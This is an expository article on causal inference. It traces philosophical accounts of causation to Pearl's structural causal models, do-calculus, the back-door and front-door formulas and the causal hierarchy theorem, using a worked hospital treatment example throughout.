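# Causal inference and counterfactuals as a foundation for reasoning about AI agents

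## From philosophical accounts of causation to causal models

Causal inference is the study of how to draw conclusions about causes and effects from data and assumptions. It depends on distinguishing the claim that two things tend to occur together from the claim that changing one would change the other, which people easily confuse. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, for example that a patient who died would have lived under another treatment. Philosophers argued about causes and counterfactuals for centuries before geneticists, statisticians, economists and computer scientists developed a mathematics for them in the twentieth century. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences now use it widely.

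Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have applied the same mathematics to agents, which are systems that choose actions to bring about outcomes. Some study what makes a system an agent and which behaviour its training rewards. Others study how an agent should choose, and still others use causal models to test explanations of what happens inside a trained neural network.

Suppose a hospital records how severe each patient's illness was, whether doctors gave a certain treatment, and whether the patient recovered. In the records, treated patients recover less often than untreated ones. The treatment may do harm, or doctors may give it mainly to patients who were likely to do badly anyway. A computer system that learns from these records to recommend treatment has to distinguish these two explanations, and it cannot do so by comparing the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients,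 however many patients there are.

### Regularities and common causes

Hume argued in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion* (1748) that when one billiard ball strikes another, we see the first ball move and then the second, but we don't see any power or necessity that ties the two motions together. Events, he wrote, "seem conjoined, but never connected". After many similar cases, a person comes by habit to expect the second event on seeing the first, and Hume held that the idea of necessary connection is a copy of this feeling of expectation.

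Hume then defined a cause as a thing that comes before another, where something like the second always follows anything like the first. He added, as though only rephrasing this, that without the first thing the second would never have existed. This is a different definition, because it concerns what would have happened rather than what always happens. The philosopher David Lewis built his counterfactual theory of causation on this idea in 1973. In the same paragraph, Hume also remarked that the only immediate use of the sciences is to teach people how to control future events by their causes. Later writers developed each of these three ideas into a separate approach.

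The regularity approach came first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* warns against reading Hume as simply a regularity theorist, since he was also explaining where the idea of causation comes from. It credits John Stuart Mill with turning the regularities into a theory. Mill saw that a gunshot is not always followed by a death. He concluded that the cause of a death, strictly speaking, is the whole set of conditions present at the time, including the aim, the wind and the victim's position, which together are always followed by a death.

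Common causes are a problem for any such theory. When air pressure drops, the needle of a barometer falls and a storm arrives. Storms follow falling needles as regularly as they follow falling pressure, yet the needle does not cause the storm. J. L. Mackie responded in 1974 by defining a cause as an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. The gunshot meets this definition because, although the shot alone does not guarantee a death and people die in other ways, the shot was necessary in that particular combination of circumstances. The falling needle does not meet it, because the same weather would bring a storm even without a barometer.

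The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a concession as much as a solution. In Mackie's theory, striking a match can cause it to light even if most struck matches don't, so the theory loses the simple observable succession that made Hume's idea attractive. Mackie's answer also depends on comparing two situations that are alike except for the barometer, which is the comparison an experimenter would try to create.

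### Screening off and the problem of direction

Since few causes are followed by their effects without exception, other philosophers replaced regularity with probability and proposed that a cause makes its effect more likely. The barometer is a problem for them too, because a falling needle does make a storm more likely. Hans Reichenbach supplied the standard diagnosis in 1956. In his terminology, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains it, C screens off B from A when

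P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C),

where P(A | C) is the probability of A given C. An equivalent statement is that P(A | B and C) = P(A | C): for someone who already knows C, learning B makes no difference to the probability of A. Among days with the same air pressure, the needle carries no further information about storms. If the hospital's treatment did nothing at all, and doctors chose patients by severity alone, then among equally ill patients the treated and the untreated would recover equally often.

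Screening off helps to expose a spurious cause, but it leaves the direction of causation open. Suppose that A and B are correlated and that C screens off one from the other. A might cause C, which causes B. The chain might run the other way, from B through C to A. Or C might cause both. The probability of any combination of values a, b and c then takes one of these forms:

- A → C → B: P(a) P(c | a) P(b | c)
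- A ← C ← B: P(b) P(c | b) P(a | c)
- A ← C → B: P(c) P(a | c) P(b | c)

All three products are equal, because P(a) P(c | a) and P(c) P(a | c) are both the probability of a and c together, and the same holds for b and c. Any data that fit one of the structures therefore fit the others. Knowing which event came first would often show which structure is correct, but Reichenbach wanted to explain the direction of time by the direction of causation, so he could not assume the order of events.

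One arrangement of three variables produces a different pattern of dependence from the others. If A and B are separate causes of C, they are independent until someone learns the value of C, and then they become dependent. For example, a fire or burnt toast can set off a smoke alarm. The two are unrelated in general, but once the alarm is ringing, ruling out burnt toast makes a fire more likely. Probabilities can therefore reveal some causal arrows, provided that no unrecorded common cause is producing the pattern.

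### Causes as handles

Hume's remark about control suggests a different starting point, the manipulability theory of causation. It holds that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way changes E. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, statisticians and designers of experiments found this idea natural, while most philosophers thought it either circular or too closely tied to what human beings can do.

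In an influential version from 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that one event causes another if and only if bringing about the first would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about the second. Moving the barometer needle by hand does not bring about a storm, so the needle is not a cause of storms. They believed their account avoided circularity because everyone knows from an early age, without needing a theory of causation, what it is to achieve one thing by doing another.

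Free action is not enough to distinguish causes from correlations. An agent might watch the air pressure and freely choose to set the needle to match it, and the needle would still predict storms. A doctor might freely give patients a drug that does nothing, and they might improve because they expect to. Defining causation through free action also runs into trouble with causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the friction between continental plates that caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. Menzies and Price replied that seismologists can manipulate models that resemble the plates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a model resembles the plates in the relevant way only if the same causal processes operate in both. The definition then relies on the notion of causation that it was supposed to explain.

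James Woodward, in work published in 2003, left out the free agent and described the right sort of change, which he called an intervention, by its causal features alone. A process I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

- I is the only cause of X, so that the usual causes of X no longer have any influence on it.
- I does not cause Y by any route that bypasses X.
- I does not itself result from something that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
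- I leaves unchanged every other cause of Y, except those that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

A coin toss that decides which patients receive a treatment comes close to this. It overrides the doctors' judgement and is unrelated to how ill anyone is. As long as patients cannot tell which pill they have received, the toss affects recovery only through the treatment.

All four conditions mention causes, which seems to strengthen the charge of circularity. Woodward replied that the circularity is not vicious. To judge whether the coin toss is an intervention on treatment with respect to recovery, a researcher must know something about what influences the toss and about its side effects. She need not know whether treatment affects recovery, which is what she is trying to find out. If she had to know that already, it would be hard to see how anyone could learn a causal fact from an experiment.

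The reply means giving up on explaining causation in non-causal terms, but Woodward's account still has definite consequences. It implies that a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause its death, because an intervention on the watering would change whether the plant dies. Theories that require a physical process to carry energy from cause to effect imply instead that omissions cause nothing. Woodward's account also covers causes that humans cannot manipulate. Newtonian theory determines how the tides would differ if the moon's pull were different, and for Woodward this is enough to make the pull a cause, even if no physical process could change it without also affecting the tides in some other way.

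### Wright, Neyman and Haavelmo

Scientists had been building formal tools for such questions long before Woodward wrote. The American geneticist Sewall Wright invented path analysis in 1918 and developed it in papers from 1920 and 1921. *Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024) reconstructs his study of guinea pigs, in which he wanted to find out how much heredity and environment each account for differences in coat pattern. He could not determine this from the correlation between littermates, because it combines the effects of everything that makes two animals resemble each other.

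Wright drew a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and attached a number to each arrow, its path coefficient. The square of the coefficient is the share of the variation in the effect that the cause accounts for. If heredity (h), the environment that littermates share (e) and irregularities in development (d) are the only direct causes of an animal's coat pattern, and are independent of one another, then

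h² + e² + d² = 1.

The correlation between two animals is a sum over the routes that connect them, and each route contributes the product of the coefficients along it. Two littermates have one connecting route through each parent and one through their common environment, so

r = 2h²a²b² + e²,

where b belongs to the arrow from a parent's genes to a germ cell and a to the arrow from the germ cell to the offspring's genes. Mendel's laws of inheritance gave Wright the values of a and b, and his data gave him r. From these and further equations of the same kind he calculated that, in a randomly mating stock, heredity accounted for 42.2% of the variation and developmental irregularity for 57.5%, which left almost nothing for the shared environment.

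Wright could reach a causal conclusion because he started with causal knowledge, drawing the arrows from what he knew about inheritance. As Dong points out, the method cannot derive them from correlations. His approach offended the followers of Karl Pearson, the leading statistician of the day, who had argued in 1911 that science should replace the idea of causation with that of correlation. One of them, Henry Niles, attacked Wright in 1922. He denied that causation differed from correlation, and argued that an accurate diagram would have to include the causes of the causes, and their causes, until it covered the universe. He also redrew Wright's diagrams without arrowheads and got impossible values from them.

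Dong takes the worry about the universe seriously. Wright could answer only that isolating part of the world works well enough in practice. Later theorists showed that a diagram may leave out the history of its outermost variables as long as those variables are statistically independent of one another. A model of the hospital therefore need not explain why people fall ill, unless something missing from the records influences both the choice of treatment and the chance of recovery. In *The Method of Path Coefficients* (1934), Wright was still correcting misunderstandings of what the method was for, and the method had little influence until sociologists rediscovered it in the 1960s.

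*On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*, published by the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and available in English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), begins with a table of the yield each plot would give if planted with each variety of crop. A farmer who plants one variety on a plot observes only one of that plot's potential yields. Neyman derived a formula for the uncertainty in a comparison between two varieties, which depends on the correlation between their potential yields on the same plot. Since no experiment can measure that correlation, he advised setting it to 1, at the risk of overstating the uncertainty. Wright's diagrams had described how one quantity influences another across a population, while Neyman's table also represented what would have happened to the same plot if it had been planted with a different variety.

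Trygve Haavelmo took the corresponding step in economics in papers published in 1943 and 1944. Heckman and Pinto (2015), in *Causal Analysis After Haavelmo*, credit him with separating the definition of a causal quantity from its identification. An economist first defines the quantity in a hypothetical model, where some inputs vary while the others stay fixed, and only then asks whether the available data are enough to compute it. Heckman and Pinto call Haavelmo's papers the first rigorous treatment of causality, which is debatable given Neyman's work twenty years earlier. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, makes the narrower claim that Haavelmo was the first to recognise that economic models could guide policy.

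A pair of equation systems in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why the separation matters. Let U, V and W stand for unobserved influences. With simple numbers filled in, the systems are

- Y = 2X + U and Z = X + 3Y + V
- Y = 2X + U and Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V

Substituting the equation for Y into the first equation for Z gives the second, so both systems imply the same correlations among X, Y and Z. But if someone raises Y by one unit from outside while leaving X alone, Z rises by 3 in the upper system and does not change in the lower one. An economist can rule out the lower system, in which W contains U, by assuming that unobserved influences are independent of each other. The conclusion then depends on that assumption, which the data on X, Y and Z cannot confirm.

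### Graphs, equations and interventions

Two books gave these methods a common mathematical form: *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, and *Causality* (2000), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Both start from variables. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as whether a patient recovers or how many days recovery takes.

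A causal graph is a diagram of variables and arrows. An arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y, and no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether an influence counts as direct depends on which variables the graph contains, since adding an intermediate variable can turn a direct cause into an indirect one. The hospital's graph has three arrows: severity → treatment, severity → recovery, and treatment → recovery. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of an action and its apparent effect.

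Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines showed how to infer causal graphs from data. They assumed that each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything that is not one of its effects, and that no independence in the data is a numerical coincidence. Under these assumptions, the pattern of dependence and independence rules out many graphs, and sometimes all but one. This is substantial progress on Reichenbach's problem of direction, but the second assumption can fail. Suppose a drug speeds recovery directly but also suppresses appetite, and the loss of appetite slows recovery by exactly the same amount. Recovery is then independent of the drug in the data, although both causal routes exist.

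Pearl's central object is the structural causal model, a set of equations, one per variable, that gives each variable's value from its direct causes and an unobserved background term. For severity S, treatment T and recovery R:

- S = U_S
- T = f_T(S, U_T)
- R = f_R(S, T, U_R)

The term U_T stands for everything apart from severity that influences the doctors, such as their training or a patient's wishes, and U_R stands for everything else that affects recovery. In this example the three background terms are independent. The equations contain more information than the graph, because the arrows don't show the strength or form of each influence.

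An intervention, which Pearl writes do(X=x), sets a variable to a value from outside the model. It replaces the equation for that variable and leaves the other equations unchanged. For example, do(T=1) replaces the equation T = f_T(S, U_T) with T = 1 and removes the arrow from severity to treatment in the graph. The equation for recovery stays the same but now uses the new value of T. A randomised trial does something similar in practice, since a coin toss, instead of the doctors' judgement, decides who is treated.

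The definition assumes that each equation describes a mechanism that someone could alter without altering the rest. In the working paper that preceded their article, Heckman and Pinto (2013) objected to graphs without loops as a general foundation, arguing that such graphs cannot in general handle simultaneous causation, which Haavelmo had given much attention. In a market, for instance, price and quantity influence each other.

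### A worked example

Half of the patients in the invented hospital are severely ill. Doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. A severely ill patient recovers with probability 0.5 if treated and 0.3 if not, and a mildly ill patient with probability 0.9 if treated and 0.8 if not. Among 1,000 patients this gives the following counts.

| Group | Patients | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
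|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 30 | 0.3 |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 320 | 0.8 |

The observed recovery rate among treated patients is 290 out of 500, or 0.58. Among untreated patients it is 350 out of 500, or 0.70. Each rate is an average over severe and mild cases, weighted by how common they are in that group. Treated patients are 80% severe and untreated patients 20% severe:

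- P(R=1 | T=1) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58
- P(R=1 | T=0) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70

An intervention that treats everybody does not change how many patients are severely ill, because severity comes before treatment and has its own equation. The weights are then those of the whole hospital, half and half:

- P(R=1 | do(T=1)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70
- P(R=1 | do(T=0)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

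In the raw records, the recovery rate is 12 percentage points lower for treated patients than for untreated patients, but intervening to treat patients raises the rate by 15 points. A system that learned only from the overall rates would advise against a treatment that, on average, helps both severe and mild cases. The correct figures can be calculated here because the hospital recorded severity and the example assumes there is no other confounder.

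### Three levels of question

Pearl sorted questions about causes into three levels, called the causal hierarchy. Questions of association concern which things occur together, such as how often treated patients recover. The answer is P(R=1 | T=1), or 0.58. Questions of intervention concern the effects of an action, such as what fraction of patients would recover if doctors treated everyone. The answer is P(R=1 | do(T=1)), or 0.70.

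Counterfactual questions concern a particular case whose outcome is already known. For example, if a severely ill patient received the treatment and did not recover, we can ask whether she would have recovered without it. To answer, we have to keep what we learned from her actual outcome about her background term U_R while supposing that she was not treated. The four recovery rates do not determine the answer, and neither would a perfect randomised trial, because two sets of equations can give the same rates but different answers for her. Neyman's unmeasurable correlation between the two yields of one plot is an example of the same problem. The causal hierarchy theorem, a later result, shows that knowledge at one level is almost never enough to answer every question at the level above.

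### Can anyone change just one mechanism?

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has long objected to treating an intervention as a clean replacement of one mechanism. She argues that real policies rarely work that way, because the mechanisms in a machine or an economy often depend on a shared underlying structure, so changing one changes others. A calculation with do(X=x) then describes a change that nobody could make, and it may be a poor guide to the changes that people do make. The hospital director, for example, cannot set T = 1 for every patient but can issue a guideline, which doctors will follow some of the time and which may alter other things on the wards.

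Soft interventions answer part of this objection. A soft intervention replaces the equation for a variable with a new one in which the variable may still depend on its old causes. Suppose that under the guideline doctors would treat 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones. The recovery rate would be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48 among severe cases and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85 among mild cases. The overall rate would be 0.665, compared with 0.64 under present practice. The model can therefore represent partial compliance and doctors' discretion. A policy in the technical sense, a rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions, is a replacement of this kind.

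This answer does not address the other part of the objection, because a soft intervention on treatment still leaves the equation for recovery unchanged. Suppose that treating every patient would overwork the nurses, and that recovery among treated patients would fall to 0.4 in severe cases and 0.8 in mild ones. The overall rate would then be 0.60, below both the present 0.64 and the 0.70 predicted using do(T=1). A modeller can repair this by adding the nurses' workload as a variable, with an arrow into recovery, but only if she already suspects that workload matters. She could not have learned this from the old records if the wards had never been that busy.

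## What observational data can show about the effects of actions

Observational data are records of a system that nobody has experimented on, such as the hospital's files on severity, treatment and recovery. Concluding that 70% of patients would recover if doctors treated everyone required both the files and a causal graph, which came from outside the files. Such conclusions also require an assumption that connects the arrows in a graph to the probabilities in the data.

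### The causal Markov condition

The usual assumption is the causal Markov condition: given its direct causes, a variable is independent of every other variable except its own direct and indirect effects. An equivalent form is more convenient for calculation. The probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor per variable, and each factor is the probability of that variable's value given the values of its direct causes. For severity s, treatment t and recovery r in the hospital's graph,

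P(s, t, r) = P(s) P(t | s) P(r | s, t).

Pearl and Thomas Verma proved in 1991 that the condition holds in every acyclic structural causal model whose background terms are independent of one another. Pearl concludes that a model includes enough variables once the causes it leaves out are independent. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines treat the condition as an empirical claim about well-chosen variables and point out that randomised trials rely on it. If a coin toss decides who gets a drug, and the people who got it recover more often, researchers conclude that the drug affects recovery. They could not conclude this if two variables were sometimes correlated when neither affected the other and they had no common cause.

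The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several cases in which the condition fails. Measurements on a pair of distant quantum particles can be perfectly correlated although neither affects the other and no local common cause screens them off. Variables that overlap by definition, such as X + Y and Y + Z, are correlated for non-causal reasons. Coarse measurement is the case most likely to affect a hospital. Suppose illness varies on a ten-point scale, but the files record only "severe" or "mild". If doctors treat the worst of the severe cases more often, treated patients in the "severe" group are still sicker on average than untreated ones, so comparing them removes only part of the confounding.

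### Chains, forks and colliders

In a large graph it is hard to see which independences the Markov condition implies. Pearl's test for this is d-separation. A path between two variables is any route along the arrows, whichever way they point, that visits no variable twice. A variable on the path is a collider if the arrows on both sides of it point into it. A set of variables Z blocks the path if either of the following is true:

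- Z contains a variable on the path that is not a collider.
- The path has a collider, and Z contains neither the collider nor any of its effects.

If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then Z d-separates them, and the Markov condition implies that X and Y are independent given Z.

Three variables in a row can form a chain (A → C → B), a fork (A ← C → B) or a collider (A → C ← B). In a chain or a fork, the path between A and B is open, and conditioning on C closes it. In a collider, the path is closed until we condition on C.

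| Structure | A and B | A and B, given C |
|---|---|---|
| A → C → B | dependent | independent |
| A ← C → B | dependent | independent |
| A → C ← B | independent | dependent |

The chain and the fork are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same independences. Their formulas for the probability of a, b and c are also equal, so no amount of observational data on these variables can distinguish them. For the collider, the formula is P(a) P(b) P(c | a, b). Summing over c gives P(a) P(b), so A and B are independent as long as cases are not selected by their value of C.

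Researchers can easily select data this way by accident. Suppose that 10% of the people in a town have pneumonia and, independently, 10% have a broken leg. The hospital admits everyone with either condition and nobody else. In the town, 10% of people without pneumonia have a broken leg. In the hospital, every patient without pneumonia has one, because that is the only other reason for admission. Among pneumonia patients, the figure is still 10%. Someone who studied only the hospital's files would find a strong negative correlation between two conditions that are independent in the town.

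### Faithfulness and what it leaves open

The Markov condition implies independences but never implies that two variables are dependent, so researchers who infer graphs from data also assume the converse, called faithfulness, which is that the data contain no other independences. A drug that speeds recovery directly but slows it equally by suppressing appetite violates faithfulness, because the two effects cancel out and leave recovery independent of the drug.

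Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that in linear models the parameter values that produce such cancellations have measure zero. Roughly, this means that parameters drawn at random from a continuous range would have no chance of cancelling exactly. The result is less reassuring for designed systems, which may be built to make effects cancel. A thermostat makes a furnace burn more fuel when it is cold outside to keep the room at the same temperature, so the room's temperature may show almost no correlation with the weather or the fuel burned. Near cancellations are also hard to distinguish from exact ones in a finite sample.

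Unrecorded common causes weaken the conclusion further, because the collider's pattern of dependence would also appear if one hidden variable influenced both A and C and another influenced both B and C. Given faithfulness, the pattern still shows that C causes neither A nor B, but it no longer shows that A or B causes C.

Assumptions about the form of the equations can sometimes determine the direction of an influence when independences do not. Shimizu and colleagues showed in 2006 that the data determine the whole graph if all influences are linear, no common causes are missing and at most one background term follows a bell curve. But Christopher Meek showed in 1995 that when variables take a few discrete values, such as treated or untreated, and nothing is known about the equations, data can identify a graph only up to Markov equivalence.

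Arrows join all three pairs of variables in the hospital's graph, so the graph implies no independence, and any way of redirecting the arrows that avoids a cycle fits the records equally well. Suppose that the hospital had recorded severity a week after treatment began, and that the treatment had made some patients severely ill. The arrow would then run from treatment to severity, making severity part of how the treatment affects recovery. Nothing would confound treatment and recovery, so the raw recovery rates of 0.58 with treatment and 0.70 without it would be the rates expected if everyone or no one were treated. The same 1,000 records would then imply that treatment lowers recovery by 12 percentage points, whereas under the original graph they imply that it raises recovery by 15. Choosing between the two graphs requires knowing when and how the hospital recorded severity.

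### The back-door formula

Given a graph, the Markov condition makes it possible to derive the effect of an intervention. Setting treatment to t from outside replaces the equation for treatment, so the factor P(t | s) disappears. The factors for severity and recovery stay as they were:

P(s, r | do(T=t)) = P(s) P(r | s, t).

Adding up over the values of severity gives

P(r | do(T=t)) = Σ P(r | s, t) P(s), summed over s.

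The ordinary conditional probability P(r | t) is the same sum with P(s | t) in place of P(s). The earlier calculation used these two sets of weights to get 0.58 and 0.70.

Adjusting for all the direct causes of an action in this way always works, but it may require variables that nobody recorded. Pearl's back-door criterion identifies other sets of variables that will do. A set Z is sufficient for estimating the effect of X on Y if no member of Z is an effect of X, and if Z blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X. Such a path enters X by the back door, and it can carry a correlation that X did not produce. When Z meets the criterion,

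P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over z.

Suppose doctors decide on treatment using only a nurse's triage score. The back-door path is then treatment ← score ← severity → recovery, and adjusting for the score blocks it. A researcher could therefore estimate the effect of treatment even if the hospital had never recorded severity.

Adjusting for everything in the files can introduce bias. Suppose that wealth influences whether a patient gets treatment, age influences recovery, and both influence whether the patient has a private room. The room is then a collider on the path treatment ← wealth → room ← age → recovery. This path is blocked unless the researcher adjusts for the room, which opens it and biases the estimate. The formula also needs some patients of every kind under each option. If doctors had treated every severe case, the files would contain no recovery rate for untreated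 severe cases, and the sum would be missing a term.

### The front-door formula

An effect can be identifiable even when no recorded variable blocks the back door. Suppose the hospital has lost its severity records but knows whether doctors prescribed the drug (X), whether the patient actually took it (M), and whether the patient recovered (R). Prescriptions still depend on severity. Whether a patient takes the drug depends only on the prescription and on chance events, such as the pharmacy running out. The prescription affects recovery only by changing whether the patient takes the drug. The graph is X → M → R, with severity as a hidden common cause of X and R.

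The derivation uses two smaller effects:

- Nothing confounds X and M, because the only other path between them, X ← severity → R ← M, has a collider at R. So P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x).
- The back-door path from M to R is M ← X ← severity → R, and X blocks it. So P(r | do(m)) = Σ P(r | x', m) P(x'), summed over x'. The prime marks a value of X that runs over all the prescriptions in the records.

Since the whole effect of X passes through M, putting these together gives the front-door formula:

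P(r | do(x)) = Σ P(m | x) [Σ P(r | x', m) P(x')], with the outer sum over m and the inner sum over x'.

For example, suppose doctors prescribe the drug to half of the patients. Of those with a prescription, 90% take the drug. Of those without one, 10% get it from another ward and take it. If taking the drug has the same effects as treatment in the original example, the files will show these rates.

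| Prescribed | Taken | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.58 |
| Yes | No | 0.40 |
| No | Yes | 0.82 |
| No | No | 0.70 |

Averaging over prescriptions gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.70 if everyone takes the drug and 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.55 if nobody does. Prescribing it to everyone would therefore give a rate of 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.685, and prescribing it to nobody would give 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.565. Prescription raises the recovery rate by 12 percentage points, even though in the raw data the rate is 15 points lower among patients with a prescription than among those without one.

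Pearl's best-known application is to smoking, with tar in the lungs as the intermediate variable. His 1994 paper *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* suggested that such a formula could measure the effect of smoking on cancer without an experiment. This requires two strong assumptions, that smoking causes cancer only through tar and that the hidden factor linking smoking to cancer does not also influence tar. In the hospital example, the formula would fail if nurses withheld the drug from the sickest patients.

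### The rules of do-calculus

Pearl's do-calculus generalises these derivations with three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. For disjoint sets of variables X, Y, Z and W, each rule holds if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in an altered version of the graph.

- **Rule 1, adding or dropping an observation:** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w). The altered graph omits the arrows into X. In words, an observation that carries no further information about Y once X has been set may be ignored.
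- **Rule 2, exchanging an action for an observation:** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w). The altered graph omits the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z. If only back-door paths remain between Z and Y, and all of them are blocked, then seeing Z is as good as setting it.
- **Rule 3, adding or dropping an action:** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w). The altered graph omits the arrows into X and the arrows into every member of Z that is not a cause, direct or indirect, of something in W once the arrows into X are gone. An action that has no way of influencing Y may be ignored.

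Rule 3 has this exception because an observed effect of Z can carry information about why Z took the value it did. The test accounts for that information only if the arrows into Z stay in the graph.

Deriving the back-door formula takes two applications of the rules of do-calculus. By ordinary probability, P(r | do(t)) = Σ P(r | do(t), s) P(s | do(t)), summed over s. If we remove the arrow out of treatment, the only path from treatment to recovery goes through severity, and conditioning on severity blocks it, so rule 2 lets us replace P(r | do(t), s) with P(r | t, s). If we instead remove the arrow into treatment, the only path from treatment to severity is blocked by a collider at recovery, so rule 3 lets us replace P(s | do(t)) with P(s). The result is Σ P(r | t, s) P(s), which we can compute from the files.

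*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines an effect as identifiable if any two models that satisfy the researcher's assumptions and give the same probabilities for the recorded variables also give the same effect. Pearl proved early on that the rules of the do-calculus never lead to a wrong answer, but he could only conjecture that they were sufficient to derive every identifiable effect. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved the conjecture in 2006, as did Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*. This means that if no sequence of steps removes every do from the expression, then two models exist that fit the graph and the data equally well but give different effects. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, by Shpitser and Pearl, extended the result to effects within a subgroup.

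In *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) show that Pearl overstated these results in 2012 when he wrote that they closed the chapter on identification without assumptions about the form of the equations. They give what they believe is the first general definition of completeness and confirm that the 2006 results meet it. But those results assume that the researcher has the joint probabilities of all the recorded variables. If she has only an arbitrary collection of partial tables, the rules can fail. Their counterexample has four recorded variables and three tables, each covering two of the variables. The tables and the graph together determine the joint probabilities of another pair, but no sequence of the rules produces a formula for them. Researchers who combine partial records from several hospitals could be in this position.

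The calculus can also show when results carry over from one place to another. Suppose a second hospital differs from the first only in that 90% of its patients are severely ill. Reweighting the first hospital's recovery rates gives an overall rate of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54 if the second hospital's doctors treat everyone and 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35 if they treat no one. This works because severity precedes treatment and the effects of treatment within each severity group are the same at both hospitals. If the second hospital also gave a different dose, the first hospital's figures would not be enough.

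### When nobody recorded severity

Suppose the original hospital recorded only treatment and recovery. Severity still influences both, and no other variable can replace it, so the do-calculus produces no formula for the effect of treatment. The data still limit what the effect could be, and simple counting gives those limits.

Of the 1,000 patients, doctors treated 500, and 290 of those recovered. Nobody knows how many of the other 500 would have recovered with treatment. If none would have, the recovery rate under universal treatment would be 0.29, and if all would have, it would be 0.79. Similarly, 350 of the 500 untreated patients recovered, so the recovery rate if doctors treated nobody lies between 0.35 and 0.85. The effect of treatment is the difference between the two rates:

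- Lowest possible effect: 0.29 − 0.85 = −0.56
- Highest possible effect: 0.79 − 0.35 = 0.44

If recovery here means survival, the records are therefore compatible with a treatment that causes 56 more deaths per hundred patients and with one that prevents 44. Without data, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the records halve the range. When treatment and recovery each have two values, such records always leave a range exactly 1 wide, because each patient's record shows only one of the two outcomes, the one with treatment or the one without. The range also always includes zero, because a hidden factor could be responsible for the whole correlation. A million more records of the same kind would make the figures 0.29 and 0.35 more precise, but the sign of the effect would remain just as uncertain.

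Additional assumptions can narrow the range of possible effects. Suppose that doctors tend to treat the patients with the worst prospects. Then the untreated patients, if treated, would have recovered at least as often as the treated patients did, and the treated patients, without treatment, would have recovered no more often than the untreated patients did. Treating everyone would therefore produce a recovery rate of at least 0.58, and treating no one would produce a rate of at most 0.70, so the effect could not be lower than −0.12. This assumption is plausible and much weaker than a full model of severity. It rules out most of the negative range, but the effect could still be either positive or negative.

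### The causal hierarchy theorem

Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved in 2022 that the hospital's difficulty is general. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns questions at three levels, association, intervention and counterfactual. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) defines a higher level as collapsing to a lower one, relative to a particular model, if every model that agrees with that model on all lower-level questions also agrees with it on all higher-level questions. Complete knowledge of the lower level is then enough to answer every question at the higher level. The theorem states that collapse occurs only for a set of models of measure zero.

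"Almost all models" means that if each model is a point in a space, the models for which a level collapses take up no volume, just as a line drawn on a square takes up no area. Such models can still exist. For example, in a fully deterministic model, knowing the effects of every intervention is enough to determine every counterfactual. The step from association to intervention, however, has no exceptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that, without some further assumption, the probabilities of the observed variables never determine all the effects of interventions.

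For example, the records of treatment and recovery fit two models equally well. In one, there is no hidden factor and treatment lowers recovery by 12 points. In the other, treatment does nothing and a hidden factor produces the whole correlation. Both models give the right probability for everything recorded, so the records provide no evidence against either. The theorem already assumes that these probabilities are known exactly, so even an infinite sample would not help. Choosing between the models requires a different kind of information, such as a record of severity, a randomised trial, or knowledge that rules one of them out.

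The theorem is consistent with the back-door and front-door formulas. It covers every possible structural causal model, including those with arbitrary hidden causes, while a researcher with a graph has already excluded most of these models. Models in a set of measure zero may still be common in practice, because the systems people study may not resemble random draws from the space of all models.

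### Is probability theory enough?

Pearl has often drawn a stronger conclusion from such facts. He told an interviewer in 2018 that "there is no way to answer causal questions without snapping out of statistical vocabulary". The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote in 2019 that he found it baffling that Pearl and his colleagues complicated statistical problems by adding a causal structure. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, quote both men and largely side with Gelman. They argue that ordinary probability is enough to answer any causal question if the researcher writes down a joint probability distribution for every situation she cares about, including those that have not occurred.

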